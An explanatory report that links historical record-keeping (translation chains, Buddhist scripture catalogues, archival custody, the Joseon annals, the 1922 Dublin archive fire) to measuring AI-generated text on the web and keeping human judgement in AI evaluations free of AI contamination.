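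Some translators changed the ideas as well. The scholars around al-Kindi, a ninth-century philosopher at the Abbasid court, reworked pagan Greek philosophy for readers who believed in one God. They adapted part of Plotinus's work into what became known as the *Theology of Aristotle*. They also rearranged propositions from the *Elements of Theology* by Proclus, a fifth-century philosopher, into a short book on the first cause of the universe. This book also circulated under Aristotle's name.

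That book reached Latin readers through Toledo, a Spanish city that Christian rulers had captured in 1085 and that held many Arabic books. Gerard of Cremona went there in the twelfth century to find the *Almagest*, learned Arabic and translated dozens of works. Demand mattered here too. Gutas cites a scholarly consensus that a new class of lay teachers in western Europe wanted knowledge that didn't come from the Church. Gerard translated al-Kindi's version of Proclus as the *Book of Causes*, and universities taught it as a work by Aristotle.

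In 1268 William of Moerbeke translated Proclus's *Elements* into Latin directly from Greek. Thomas Aquinas compared the translation with the *Book of Causes* and realised that the latter was an extract from Proclus. Readers had misattributed the book for about four centuries, and Aquinas could correct the mistake because Greek scribes had kept copying Proclus's original.

Nobody can make that comparison for Books V to VII of the *Conics*. The best available check is to compare another of Thabit's translations, of Nicomachus's introduction to arithmetic, with the surviving Greek. This shows how closely he followed the original and how he handled technical terms. He may have worked differently on a harder book, but this is still better evidence than the smoothness of his Arabic.

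Each additional translation makes checking more important. Suppose a text goes from Greek to Syriac to Arabic to Latin, and each translator gets 95% of the sentences right. If nobody goes back to an earlier version, about 86% of the sentences will still be right in the Latin (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the Latin reader can't tell which ones are wrong.

AI evaluators take a similar risk when they use a language model to translate a human-written test. A model that misunderstands a medical term in Swahili might mistranslate the question and then answer the mistranslated version "correctly". The translated test is then no longer independent of the model, so evaluators need to keep the original and have someone who knows both languages check the translation.

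### Sorting genuine scriptures from false ones

Chinese Buddhists had to decide which texts were really translations. From the second century, translators produced Chinese versions of scriptures from India and Central Asia. Because the texts circulated in handwritten copies, anyone who could write might compose a new scripture and present it as a translation. Monks responded by compiling catalogues. In *Catalogues of Scriptures*, Tokuno counts about eighty by the end of the eighteenth century, a third of which survive. The early catalogues helped determine which texts entered the Buddhist canon.

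The monk Dao'an (312–385) compiled one of the first catalogues of Chinese Buddhist texts. It is lost, but Sengyou preserved part of it in his own catalogue, finished in about 515. Sengyou recorded whether each text had a known translator, whether other translations existed, and whether it was abridged or spurious. A text could count as scripture only if it had come from abroad. A young nun called Sengfa recited scriptures that nobody had translated, and the emperor summoned her to court in 505. *Three Sui Buddhist Catalogues and Imperial Patronage* (2025) recounts that Sengyou still classed her recitations as spurious.

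Many early translations were anonymous, so cataloguers often had to use style to judge who had made them. Patheos' *What is the True Buddhadharma*, drawing on work by the historian Tanya Storch, describes style as the main test. This test was weak because forgers could imitate a translator's style and translators could change their own.

A scripture looked more trustworthy if it had a known translator, which gave cataloguers a reason to invent attributions. In 597 the cataloguer Fei Changfang altered or made up many of them so that fewer scriptures would look suspicious. Earlier catalogues named no translator for one short text about a demon testing a disciple of the Buddha, but Fei credited it to Zhi Qian, who had worked more than three centuries before.

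Tokuno considers Zhi Sheng's *Record of Buddhist Teachings Compiled During the Kaiyuan Era*, from 730, the most critical and thorough of the catalogues. Zhi Sheng separated genuine scriptures from 14 doubtful ones that needed further study and 392 that he judged spurious. Yet he accepted some of Fei's inventions, including the attribution to Zhi Qian. He also accepted *The Awakening of Faith*, an influential treatise that a catalogue of 594 had listed as doubtful because it was missing from the records of its supposed translator. Most scholars now think it was written in China. Zhi Sheng's list appears to match the first printed Chinese canon, and it also influenced the standard modern edition of 1924–1934, so some of Fei's false attributions are still in print.

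Style is just as unreliable for sorting human writing from AI output, and a label that someone adds years later, as Fei did, can look well established because later catalogues repeat it. The cataloguers had an advantage in scale, since Zhi Sheng had only a few hundred suspect texts to examine, whereas nobody can read the whole web.

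## How archives kept records trustworthy

The Chinese cataloguers had to judge scriptures long after the translators had died, often with little evidence besides style. Archivists try to avoid this problem by making sure that a record always has a known custodian, starting from when it is written.

An archive holds records that people made in the course of business, such as court judgments, tax rolls and letters between officials, and it often has the only copy. A library mostly collects published books, which exist in other copies, and arranges them by subject or author. Archivists instead group records by the office that produced them, a rule the French interior ministry set out in 1841, and try to keep them in that office's own order. A letter about a disputed field then stays next to the reply and the judge's decision, so a reader can see why somebody wrote it. The order also makes forgery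 harder, because a false letter has to fit the papers around it.

### The case for unbroken custody

Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at the Public Record Office in London, gave the classic defence of this practice in his 1922 *Manual of Archive Administration*. He defined archives as documents that people drew up or used in a transaction and then kept for their own information, in their own custody or that of their legitimate successors.

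Jenkinson thought such records had two advantages as evidence. They were impartial about the questions historians later asked, since a medieval customs clerk was trying to collect duty, not influence historians. They were also likely to be authentic, because the office that made them relied on them and could say who had held them ever since. That documented sequence of holders is the chain of custody. If a charter spends thirty years in a private collection before returning to the archive, nobody can rule out that someone altered or replaced it.

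He also thought archivists shouldn't choose which records to destroy, because their own idea of what mattered would shape the evidence. He wanted the office that made the records to weed them before handing them over. Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives argued instead in *Modern Archives* (1956) that archivists had to select, because modern governments produced far more paper than anyone could keep. Leaving the choice to officials also risks bias, since they may want to discard records that embarrass them.

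Custody can't make a false record true, which is a harder problem for Jenkinson. A clerk who invents a receipt and files it the same afternoon creates a document with a perfect chain of custody. Medieval monks forged charters granting them land and then guarded the forgeries for centuries. Custody also doesn't keep out AI contamination, such as diagnoses that doctors accepted from an AI system and then entered in a hospital's records.

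### How scholars caught forgeries

When a document's custody could not show whether it was genuine, scholars examined the document itself. In the Donation of Constantine, the fourth-century emperor appears to give the pope authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. It probably dates from the eighth century, and later supporters of the papacy used it to back claims to political power. Lorenzo Valla challenged its authenticity in his 1440 *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (English translation by Christopher Coleman, 1922).

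Valla pointed to words that were wrong for the claimed date. The document has Constantine consulting his "satraps", a Persian title that Roman emperors of his time didn't use for their own officials. It mentions the patriarch of Constantinople, although Constantine had not yet founded the city. Valla also asked why no historian of the period had mentioned the pope taking control of half the empire.

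He was not a neutral critic, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was disputing Italian territory with the pope. But anyone who knew enough Latin could check his argument against texts from Constantine's time, so readers didn't have to trust him.

Words newer than a document's stated date can expose a careless forger, but their absence doesn't show that the document is genuine. They can also mislead, because a scribe copying a genuine charter may have modernised a word or two.

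In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch cast doubt on the oldest charters of French monasteries, which the monasteries often used as evidence that they owned land. Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, a treatise on how to judge charters. He told readers to compare a charter's parchment or papyrus, ink, handwriting, style, dating formula, seal and signatures with those of undoubted charters from the same time and place, and then to judge the document as a whole. If one witness had died before the charter's date, a copyist might have muddled a name, but if the handwriting and the seal were also a century too late, forgery was the better explanation. Papebroch accepted that he had gone too far.

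Both methods need genuine records for comparison, and a text file has no ink or parchment to examine. For a digital record, a cryptographic timestamp made when the record was created is better evidence than its style.

### The historians who followed the king

Officials of the Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, tried to make a record that was honest from the start, even about the king. For each reign they produced a day-by-day history, the *sillok*, or Veritable Records. Hur writes in *Veritable Records (Sillok) of the Chosŏn Dynasty* that the annals fill 888 volumes, excluding those of the last two kings. South Korean scholars usually leave those two out because the Japanese colonial government compiled them.

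Eight record keepers, mostly young and of fairly low rank, did the daily work. Two of them accompanied the king whenever he dealt with government business and wrote down what he and his officials said. An off-duty colleague made a clean copy, which the first two checked and stored. The record keepers then combined these notes with papers from other offices into a daily record of government. They could keep notes on secret or sensitive matters at home, and had to hand them in only when work on the annals began.

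The king was not supposed to see the annals. They record that in 1404 King Taejong fell from his horse while hunting deer and told those around him not to let the historian find out.

After a king died, the government set up a temporary bureau to compile the annals of his reign. The bureau for King Injo, who died in 1649, had about 70 officials and another 60 copyists. Three teams drafted the history from the source material, each taking every third year of the reign, and senior editors revised the draft before printing. The process could take four years.

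Staff then took nearly all the source material to a creek, soaked it, pounded it to pulp and recycled it as paper. Afterwards, nobody could work out who had written which passage. This protected the historians from revenge, but it also meant later readers couldn't check what the editors had cut. Both the second draft and the final version survive for only one king, Gwanghaegun. The bureau kept the diary of the Royal Secretariat, which gives readers an independent check on the later annals. They have much less to compare for the first two centuries because the war of 1592 destroyed most of the other detailed records from that period, as Suematsu notes in *Introduction to the Ri Dynasty Annals*.

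Officials could later consult the annals for precedents. A record keeper had to be present and log each volume taken out and returned. Hur cites a count of 45 such consultations by the end of the sixteenth century and 213 afterwards.

### How kings and factions broke the rules

The historians took decades to establish their access to the king. The second Joseon king at first refused to have them near him, and Taejong repeatedly banned them from his meetings, once after they spied on him in his private rooms. Two historians were not allowed to attend together until 1425.

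Historians also censored themselves. When officials called in the home-kept notes for King Sejong's annals in 1452, most of the historians refused to submit them. Some notes contained erasures, and others merely copied the secretariat's diary. King Sejo took the throne in a coup in 1455, and the officials who later compiled his annals required historians to sign their notes. Suematsu interprets this as an attempt to stop them from telling the truth about the coup.

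The most notorious breach came in 1498, under King Yeonsangun, while officials were compiling his father's annals. The historian Kim Il-son had written an entry that seemed to deny Sejo's right to the throne. One of the compilation's supervisors, whom Kim had also criticised, helped bring the notes to the king's attention. Yeonsangun had Kim and members of his circle executed. He later restricted what the daily record could cover and banned notes kept at home.

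King Yeonsangun's opponents deposed him in 1506 and compiled the record of his reign. In their introduction to *An Annotated Translation of Daily Records of King Yeonsangun, Chapter One*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2017) explain that many entries are short because so much source material disappeared during his persecution of scholars and historians. Modern historians also suspect that the compilers exaggerated his violence, and he had driven out the people who might have recorded his reign honestly.

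Political factions could be as dangerous as kings. In 1548 the ruling faction found passages in the daily records of 1545 and 1546 that seemed sympathetic to its opponents. According to Suematsu, it executed the writers and had the passages rewritten.

Later factions usually did less damage, because they kept the original annals of a reign when they revised them. Three kings have both an original and a revised set. King Hyeonjong's original annals fill 23 volumes and the revised annals fill 29. A reader can compare the two to see what the winning side wanted to change. If the revisers had destroyed the original, their version would have looked like the only one ever written.

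### One set out of four

For its first decades, Korea's Joseon dynasty kept its annals in a single provincial store, at Chungju. In 1439 the government's inspectors warned that this was dangerous, and officials set up two more stores, at Jeonju and Seongju. By the end of 1445, all three stores and the capital each had a handwritten copy of the first three kings' annals.

The next annals, however, existed in only one copy each. In 1466 the official Yang Seong-ji proposed printing more copies and moving the provincial stores from towns to mountains, where fire and invading armies were less likely to reach them. The government began printing copies in 1473 but left the stores in the towns. When fire destroyed the store at Seongju in 1538, officials replaced its contents from the set in the capital.

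Japanese troops landed in the spring of 1592 and took Seongju, Chungju and the capital within three weeks. All three lost their annals. Suematsu writes that residents of the capital burned the books there before the Japanese arrived. The invaders hadn't yet reached Jeonju, which gave people time to carry its set to a hermitage in the mountains. Over the following years they moved it from place to place, mostly northwards, to keep it away from the fighting.

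Between 1603 and 1606 the government printed three new sets from the Jeonju volumes. To save paper, it kept the printer's proofs as a fourth. With the original, that made five, and this time officials put most of them in remote places. Buddhist monks guarded the sets kept in the mountains.

| Set | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Capital | Mostly lost by the end of the Manchu invasion of 1636–37 |
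| Ganghwa Island (the original from Jeonju) | Damaged in the same invasion and by a fire in 1653; the rest is at Seoul National University |
| Mount Myohyang, moved to Mount Jeoksang in 1633 | Disappeared during the Korean War and turned out to be in North Korea |
| Mount Taebaek | In the National Archives of Korea in Busan |
| Mount Odae (the proofs) | Taken to Tokyo in 1912; the 1923 earthquake destroyed all but 74 of its 788 volumes |

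The 74 volumes survived because researchers had borrowed them from the library.

A rough calculation suggests why Yang's advice about mountains mattered. Suppose an invasion has a 3/4 chance of destroying each store, the share lost in 1592, and the losses are independent. With four stores, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. A fifth store raises this to 76%. If hiding the four stores in the mountains instead cuts the risk to each to 1/2, the chance rises to 94%. In reality one army threatened all the stores, so the risks weren't independent, which is another reason to put the stores where an army is unlikely to go.

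### Records for judging a powerful party

An AI developer has some of the same reasons to interfere with a test that a king had to interfere with his annals. A held-out test keeps the answer key from the developer, much as the Korean rules kept the drafts from the king. But a developer that knows which doctors gave inconvenient diagnoses can stop hiring them or pressure their employer. Hiding the doctors' names would protect them, as pulping the drafts protected the historians.

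But evaluators shouldn't copy the pulping, because they need the original labels and the labelers' names to trace mistakes and to check that people did the work. A third party could keep this material sealed and open it only for an agreed reason, such as a disputed answer. If someone corrects the answer key, the third party should keep the old version beside the new one, as the Koreans did with most of their revised annals.

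The Korean rules had a serious weakness because the government being recorded employed the historians and appointed the compilers. The rules worked while the king respected them, but in 1498 the king broke them and nobody could stop him. A modern custodian would therefore need funding and appointments that the AI developer doesn't control.

The timing also differs, because the annals came out after the king was dead, whereas a test of an AI system has to produce results while the developer is building the next model. The developer learns something about the test from each published score, so a held-out test gradually loses its secrecy in a way that the historians' drafts did not.

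### The fire in Dublin

The Public Record Office of Ireland had the kind of custody Jenkinson recommended, but most of its records were in one building at the Four Courts in Dublin. Opponents of the Anglo-Irish Treaty occupied the Four Courts in April 1922. On 30 June, in the first battle of the civil war, fire destroyed the office's record treasury, where it stored the documents. The Journal reported that Micheál Martin, Ireland's prime minister a century later, called the destruction "near total". The reading room survived but was badly damaged.

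Martin also called the idea that everything had gone for ever a "reasonable, although mistaken belief". Historians knew what to look for because Herbert Wood, an archivist at the office, had published a guide to its holdings in 1919. They also knew that many documents had existed in more than one version. Officials in Dublin had written constantly to London, where other offices filed the letters. Scholars had printed summaries, and genealogists had filled notebooks with extracts from the census.

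In the early 2010s the historian Peter Crooks led a project at Trinity College Dublin to reconstruct the letters of the medieval Irish chancery, the office that issued documents in the king's name. *Technology helps piece together archive lost in 1922 Four Courts fire* (Lillington, 2023) equates the result to a single shelf of the lost archive. The project's much larger successor, the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, opened online in 2022. By June 2026 it held 544,000 records and 340 million searchable words (Trinity College Dublin, *Over half a million historical records now freely available*, 2026). The replacement records came from more than 100 archives and libraries. According to a ministerial statement published by the Virtual Record Treasury, the culture department's funding since 2019 totals more than €6 million.

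These figures don't measure what share of the archive historians have recovered. The original office held millions of documents, and a replacement may be a full duplicate or only a two-line summary. For the years 1171 to 1307, for example, the collection includes 8,000 printed summaries of records about Ireland. A summary may preserve the names and date of a grant but leave out its conditions.

The replacements are also an uneven sample. Only four volumes of the 1821 census returns survive (Irish Heritage News, *175,000 historical records released online on 103rd anniversary of Public Record Office*, 2025). For many other households, the only evidence is in notebooks compiled before the fire by genealogists and historians, who copied records only for the families that interested them or their clients.

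Even so, the scattered copies saved far more than the building did. Hardly anyone had made them as backups, and Ireland was fortunate that officials and scholars had left so many elsewhere in the course of their ordinary work. Digital records don't always have such copies. When fire struck a South Korean government data centre in 2025, officials lost files that were stored nowhere else.

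## How much of the written record AI now produces

AI contamination of the written record is harder to notice than the loss of documents, because the record keeps growing and the new pages look much like the old ones. The public web is the best-studied case, and it matters because both evaluators and developers take much of their text from it. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Researchers have since measured much lower shares, ranging from 10% to 50% depending on which pages they count.

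### Three measurements

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly scans the public web and publishes the results. The researchers drew about 20,000 domains from each snapshot, then sampled pages within each domain. Because a simple random sample would have contained few pages from the best-connected sites, they grouped domains by how many other well-connected domains link to them and took every domain in the top group, about 900. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because AI detectors are unreliable on short passages.

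An estimated 24% of the web pages studied contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% in the top group of sites, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the bottom group, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The type of domain made a bigger difference, with 29.5% on .com and about 6% on .edu and .gov. An evaluator is therefore more likely to find human text on a university's website than on a small business's, although university pages are a very selective sample of what people write.

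In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study by the US-based Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot as written with AI. Only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code, and the detector flagged 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

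In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new material. They sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the earliest saved copy of each page, and ran each page's longest paragraph through a detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, compared with almost none before ChatGPT.

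### How old pages calibrate a detector

A detector estimates from the wording of a text whether a language model wrote it. It misses some AI text and flags some human text, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let p be the true share of AI pages and q the share that the detector flags. Its sensitivity, Se, is the fraction of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the fraction of human pages that it passes. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

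q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same formula can be used to work out the share of AI text from an imperfect detector. If a detector flags 27% of English pages, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 33%.

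To measure a detector's false-positive rate, researchers need pages that people certainly wrote, which they can get from old snapshots of the web. Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022, when AI wrote very little of the web, and treated nearly every flag in them as a mistake. They had set their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, to flag only 1% of the human text in a standard test collection. In the old snapshots, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

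Without the old snapshots, the researchers might have trusted the 1% figure and calculated that AI wrote (0.045 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or 5%, of the English web before capable chatbots existed. To confirm that the flags were errors and not early machine text, they ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

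Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) had already used old Wikipedia articles in a similar way in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They set their detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and found that the same settings flagged more than 5% of new English articles. Mabillon's method for charters also relied on comparing doubtful documents with undoubted ones. Common Crawl was not planning a detector test in 2019, but its snapshots can be used as one because it left them unchanged.

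Measuring a detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it catches, requires text that AI is known to have written, which old pages can't supply. Visokay and colleagues used test collections, some of which contained only the output of older models. The open detector caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text in the English collections but only 36% in the other languages. Their estimate of 17% for pages with no English is therefore shaky.

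Old pages also can't show how a detector treats what people write now. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, for instance, a detector may flag more human writing in 2026 than it did in 2019. A rise in flags could then come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the data can't fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of their model with this assumption put the August 2026 figure between 22.3% and 24.2%. A small pilot that instead let the false-positive rate drift continuously put it between 9% and 22%. The 24% estimate is therefore less certain than its published range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests.

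### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count all the pages online or only the new ones. Bestvater and colleagues found 10% overall but 35% among newer pages, because a snapshot from 2026 contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Their figure describes what was new in the first half of 2025, whereas Bestvater and colleagues' figure covers pages from late 2022 to mid-2026. Pages that carry a date are also not a random sample of the web.

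Estimates also depend on the kind of page sampled. The search-marketing firm Graphite estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI is the main author of about half of new English-language articles. Its sample of 55,400 pages contains only articles and "ten best" lists, which are easy to produce with a chatbot.

| Source | Pages counted | AI share | Correction for detector error |
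|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 33% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after November 2022 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% | No |
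| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | False positives only |

The gap between Visokay and colleagues' 33% and Pew's 10% is the hardest to explain, because both figures describe English pages from Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and depend mainly on the same open detector. Correcting for detector error explains little of it. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if it caught 72% of AI text, the corrected figure would be (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. The choice of text probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with too little of it, while Pew kept those pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but all of it is above 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

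The trends also seem to conflict. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite's figure has stayed near half since early 2025, the period in which Visokay and colleagues find AI text spreading fastest. If AI's share of new pages is flat, its share of all pages can keep rising as new pages replace old ones, but the rise should slow. If a fraction r of pages turns over each year and AI writes half of the replacements, AI's share of all pages, p, grows by r × (0.5 − p) a year, which shrinks as p increases. For growth to speed up, AI must be spreading through pages that aren't articles, new pages must be making up more of each snapshot, or the detectors must be producing more false positives.

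These studies are also less independent of one another than they look. All of them use at least one Pangram detector, and the company gave two of the research teams free or subsidised access, though neither reports interference. If Pangram's detectors miss a kind of AI text, it would be missing from every row of the table. Graphite also used detectors from two other companies, so its figure is a partial check on the rest.

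### What a filter lets through

An evaluator who wants human text might run a collection through an AI-text detector and discard whatever it flags. Suppose AI wrote 25% of the pages, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Of 1,000 pages, 250 are AI text, and the detector flags 225 and misses 25. The other 750 are human, and it wrongly flags 15 and passes 735. The filtered collection has 760 pages, of which 25, or 3.3%, are still AI text.

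The share of AI text left after filtering depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity and on how much AI text there was to begin with. The table shows this share with specificity fixed at 0.98. The open Pangram model's sensitivity was about 0.36 on the non-English test collection and 0.72 on one of the English ones.

| AI share before filtering | Se = 0.36 | Se = 0.72 | Se = 0.90 | Se = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
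| 10% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 17.9% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 9.3% | 1.0% |

Detectors tend to miss the same texts, so adding another one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one English collection, Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts overall but 36% of those that the open model missed. The errors of AI judges on a panel overlap in the same way.

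The filter also changes which people the collection represents. The open model wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the old bilingual pages, so someone who filtered the web this way would lose many bilingual sites along with the AI text.

A detector accurate enough to estimate a total can still be wrong about a particular author. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose organisers put the 2026 winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper.

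### Why one project stopped counting words

In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a dataset that records how often people use words. Its data ends in 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer gives several reasons, including that AI has polluted web text. For example, ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. Speer doubts that anyone has "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans".

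Word counts are especially sensitive to AI text. Suppose a language model uses a word ten times as often as people do. If it writes 25% of a collection, the word will appear 3.25 times as often as in human writing (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10). If a filter cuts the AI share to 3.3%, the count will still be about 30% too high. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of words that language models overuse, including "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. The words' combined frequency rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026.

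Some of that rise may be real human usage, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. A word count can't distinguish a person's use of "delve" from a program's. Researchers can still use wordfreq to study language up to 2021, but not to find out which words people have adopted since.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether websites had become less accurate as AI text spread. They used a language model to pick out up to five checkable claims from each site, and 50 people looked for evidence for and against them. The monthly share of false claims didn't rise with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), though most of the US adults they surveyed believed that false claims had increased with AI text.

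The test was small, however. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that each person checked claims from five articles, which makes about 250 websites, or seven or eight a month. With so few, the monthly error rate would vary a lot by chance, which could hide a moderate rise. The test also covered only claims that a checker could clearly refute, not vague or unverifiable ones.

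Even firm evidence that accuracy hadn't changed would not make AI text safe to use as ground truth, because its errors could still be the same ones the tested model makes. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, but found no significant evidence that writing style had become more uniform. Similar content doesn't prove shared errors, but it is a reason to check for them before treating several AI pages as independent sources.

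### Human writing with a model's answer in it

Some AI contamination leaves no trace in the wording. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, even though the list came from the model. People paid to label data or review papers can cause the same problem by consulting a chatbot first.

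AI-edited text can still record independent human observation. A nurse might write up a patient's symptoms from direct observation and ask a chatbot to tidy the grammar. A detector may flag the result, and the prevalence studies would then count it as AI-edited, even though the observation is still the nurse's own. Recognizing this would require knowing the record's provenance, because it can't be determined from the wording.

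Druck and Smith of Graphite also tested what happens when a chatbot answers questions from web pages that contain its own earlier answers. They gave a model pages that ChatGPT had cited for a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and collected ten answers. They then replaced one of the original pages with an article based on one of the answers, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. Across 101 such questions, the share for which all ten answers named the same people or products rose from 3% at the start to 23% after one replacement and 88% by the end. The models cited articles based on their own answers more often than human-written ones (39% against 7%), and higher quality didn't fully explain the difference.

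The simulations don't show that this is already happening on the real web, where people keep publishing new pages and search engines may filter out near-duplicates. However, a detector classified 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-generated.

### Model collapse

When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the new output can become less varied and eventually stop resembling human writing. Researchers call this model collapse. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a die. In ten rolls, there is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. A die reweighted to match those rolls can never produce the missing number again, and the next ten rolls may lose another.

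The harm from training on AI output depends on whether developers keep the original human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that, in simple linear models, the error grows without limit if each model's output replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed bound if the output accumulates alongside the human data. Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *Position* (2025) describes one group's view that any synthetic data causes serious harm, but argues that a steadily shrinking share of human data does not by itself make collapse inevitable.

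Model collapse is mainly a concern for training. Developers can keep old human text in the training data, and a small share of AI text spread over billions of pages may do little damage. Evaluators have less room for error. If the filtered collection supplies a 1,000-item answer key, about 33 of the answers will come from AI, and a model that repeats any errors in them will be marked correct. This can happen with the first contaminated key, without several generations of training.

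## Human judgement made without AI

An answer key covers only the questions that people answered when they wrote it. Evaluators need people to judge new cases to find out, for example, whether a new model gives sound advice about a drug approved last month or can review a paper that nobody has read yet. They hire members of the public online, ask specialists, or run trials that compare people working with and without AI. Nearly all of these people now have access to a chatbot.

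### Crowd workers and survey respondents

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people small sums to label data, answer surveys or rate chatbot responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through such platforms, 58 had used them to evaluate models' output, and 44 had noticed workers using AI. The evidence was often weak, since the most common signs were prose that sounded like a chatbot's and suspiciously fast answers, and only five of the 44 had run an AI detector. Six left the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

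Those figures count the researchers who have met the problem, not the answers it affects. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of affected answers directly on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. The team obtained the chat histories and work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then looked for chats that overlapped with any of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model judged whether each chat had supplied part of an answer, and the team checked its judgements against human ones on 100 submissions. Participants had used ChatGPT to help with 1.0% of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over that period.

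Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these 21 used it on only about 5% of their work. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower, because the sample excluded Prolific workers who rarely use ChatGPT.

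The safeguards against AI use were less reassuring than the rate of use. The researchers who had commissioned the work approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions that visibly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. Evaluators often collect these kinds of answers, and a ticked box has no writing style that could reveal the use of a chatbot.

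AI use also depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey run on both Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform, with about 50 people on each. The researchers' checks flagged AI use by 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the 1% rate applies to another platform, or to a task such as summarising, which a chatbot does quickly.

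### Peer reviewers

Scientific peer review depends on experts judging new work, so it resembles the harder kinds of AI evaluation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026. Some reviewers worked under a complete ban on language models. Others could use one to understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use.

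Pangram's detector classified 52% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy, so the ban evidently had some effect. But 77.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban reported no AI use, far more than the detector's 52%. Some rule-breakers may have skipped the survey or lied, and detectors often classify human reviews as AI text if a model has polished them, so neither figure reliably shows how many reviewers broke the rule.

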